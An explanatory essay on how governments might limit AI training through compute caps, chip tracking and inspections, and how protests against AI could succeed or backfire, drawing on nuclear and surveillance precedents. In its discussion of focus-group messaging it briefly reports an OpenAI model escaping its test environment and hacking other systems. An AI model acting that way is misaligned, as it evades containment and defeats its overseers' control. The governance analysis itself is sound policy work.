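Most of the world's AI computing power is in a few large data centres, so governments might be able to monitor large training runs, much as they could detect nuclear tests in the air. Barnett describes an agreement that would prohibit training above a set amount of computation. Governments would gather large clusters of chips into monitored sites, track new chips from the factory, restrict research that made the limit easier to evade, and inspect one another. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust.

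Each year that governments wait could make such a limit less effective. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous model would take 100,000 chips to train today. Five years from now, it would take about 410 chips at the slowest rate of improvement. At the fastest rate, it would take about 28 chips after two years. Inspectors could find a cluster of 100,000 chips much more easily than one of 410 or 28.

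Chips are also spreading to more countries, and governments cannot easily undo that. Once a company has trained a dangerous model, other governments may never be able to confirm that it has deleted every copy, because the files are small enough to copy easily. Society may come to depend on AI, and AI companies may gain political influence. Barnett thinks that company influence and refusals to allow inspections can be reversed, but that advances in training methods are almost impossible to reverse.

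Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and the argument depends on trends that could change. Barnett acknowledges that nobody knows when restraint would become impossible, but identifies a real problem for campaigners. Public alarm may grow as AI causes more visible harm, while enforcement becomes harder. Tracking chips now would cost much less than a pause and would keep later options open.

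### Possible targets

Data-centre sites and their power supply are the easiest targets for protest, because local officials can refuse them. Pi and colleagues recount that in October 2024 the Board of Aldermen in Peculiar, Missouri, removed data centres from the town's permitted land uses, which effectively ended a project. The closest precedents, Sentinel and the MX missile, suggest that many refused projects will move elsewhere, but that widespread refusals can limit the total built.

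State legislatures resemble the city councils that passed surveillance ordinances. One state can copy another's law, but a later legislature can weaken it, as Virginia's did with facial recognition. A company can also train its models in another state. In Europe, conflicting national rules on modified crops led companies to support common rules, and those turned out to be strict. American AI companies facing different state laws have a similar reason to ask Congress for a single national law, but they would probably lobby for weaker rules.

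Congress could restrict AI training nationwide. The best precedent is the 1992 moratorium on nuclear tests, which passed after years of defeats and after Moscow had announced its own halt. It suggests that campaigners should have a bill ready before events make it possible to pass, and that Chinese restraint would help them greatly. Without that restraint, companies and researchers could move their work abroad.

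Campaigners can also try to influence government purchasing, as opponents of Flock did. Public contracts come up for renewal, but an agency that drops one model can buy another, and the developer keeps its private customers. A government could have more effect by buying only from companies that accept outside safety tests, if several suppliers want its business.

Company staff can refuse to work on a model, but Project Maven suggests that a competitor will take their employer's place. Pressure from investors looks even less promising. In the closest precedent, Amazon's shareholders overwhelmingly rejected the 2019 proposal on facial recognition, and investors who sell their shares in protest only transfer them to other investors.

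An international agreement could prevent a company from avoiding limits by moving to another country. The test ban of 1963 suggests that governments would first agree to limit whatever they could detect most easily, probably the largest training runs. Developers might then put more effort into smaller runs and better methods, as the nuclear powers moved their tests underground. The agreement would therefore have to cover research as well.

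### Could protest backfire?

In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that even people who fear an AI catastrophe should oppose campaigns for a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, both on the left, introduced a bill for a moratorium on building data centres, and the Republican senator Josh Hawley expressed some sympathy. Leicht thinks an alliance of the populist left and right will put off the moderates whose votes any bill needs. Within hours, some Democratic moderates called the bill "idiocy" and "China First". Other politicians may condemn a pause just to show that their own proposals are reasonable.

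*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) describes how AI could also divide society more deeply, between "AI-loyalists" and people who have lost work or independence to it. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reports that President Trump has already blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concern about AI.

So far the public is less divided than this suggests. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that one message about AI worked in focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women alike. It began with jobs, children and privacy, then described an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then warned of catastrophe. Focus groups are small, and people may react differently once party leaders take sides. The nuclear freeze campaign also had broad support, but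 that was not enough to win a freeze.

Singer's thesis supports another objection, that warnings about AI's power could speed up the race. American leaders at first wanted to avoid a space race, but public alarm over Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957, pushed them into one. Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy both proposed larger defence budgets than the military needed, largely because the public feared the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. If campaigners persuade people that AI will be decisive, some will conclude that their own country must have it first. But Americans were reacting to a rival's achievements, not to a protest, and the freeze campaign later pushed a president towards arms talks during the same rivalry. A warning that nobody can control the technology gives people less reason to race than a warning that China is winning.

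Protest could also produce a law that is worse than none. Leicht expects politicians to pass a national pause before an election and leave the treaty for later. Computing power, money and researchers would then move to countries where American voters have no influence. The Sanders bill would restrict chip exports to prevent this, but Leicht replies that supply chains would move over time. This is a serious objection to an American pause without foreign agreement, but not to chip tracking or outside testing. Leicht supports transparency rules and independent audits, and protest could add pressure for those too.

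PauseAI replies to its sceptics that a movement has to be ready before an opportunity comes. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* cites a campaign across 12 national groups and a conference at the European Parliament as signs that PauseAI is preparing. The long campaign before the 1992 test moratorium supports the argument for preparing early. But an organised movement can still ask for the wrong thing when its chance comes, and Leicht mainly criticises what PauseAI asks for.

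Other critics worry that protesters are neglecting present harms. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) argues that a focus on whether future AI might escape human control pushes aside questions about who owns the data, holds the power and receives the profits. Campaigners can address both. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* notes that climate campaigners made a distant danger tangible by linking it to immediate harms such as traffic pollution. With AI, however, fixing an immediate harm may do nothing about the distant danger, as in the disputes over data centres.
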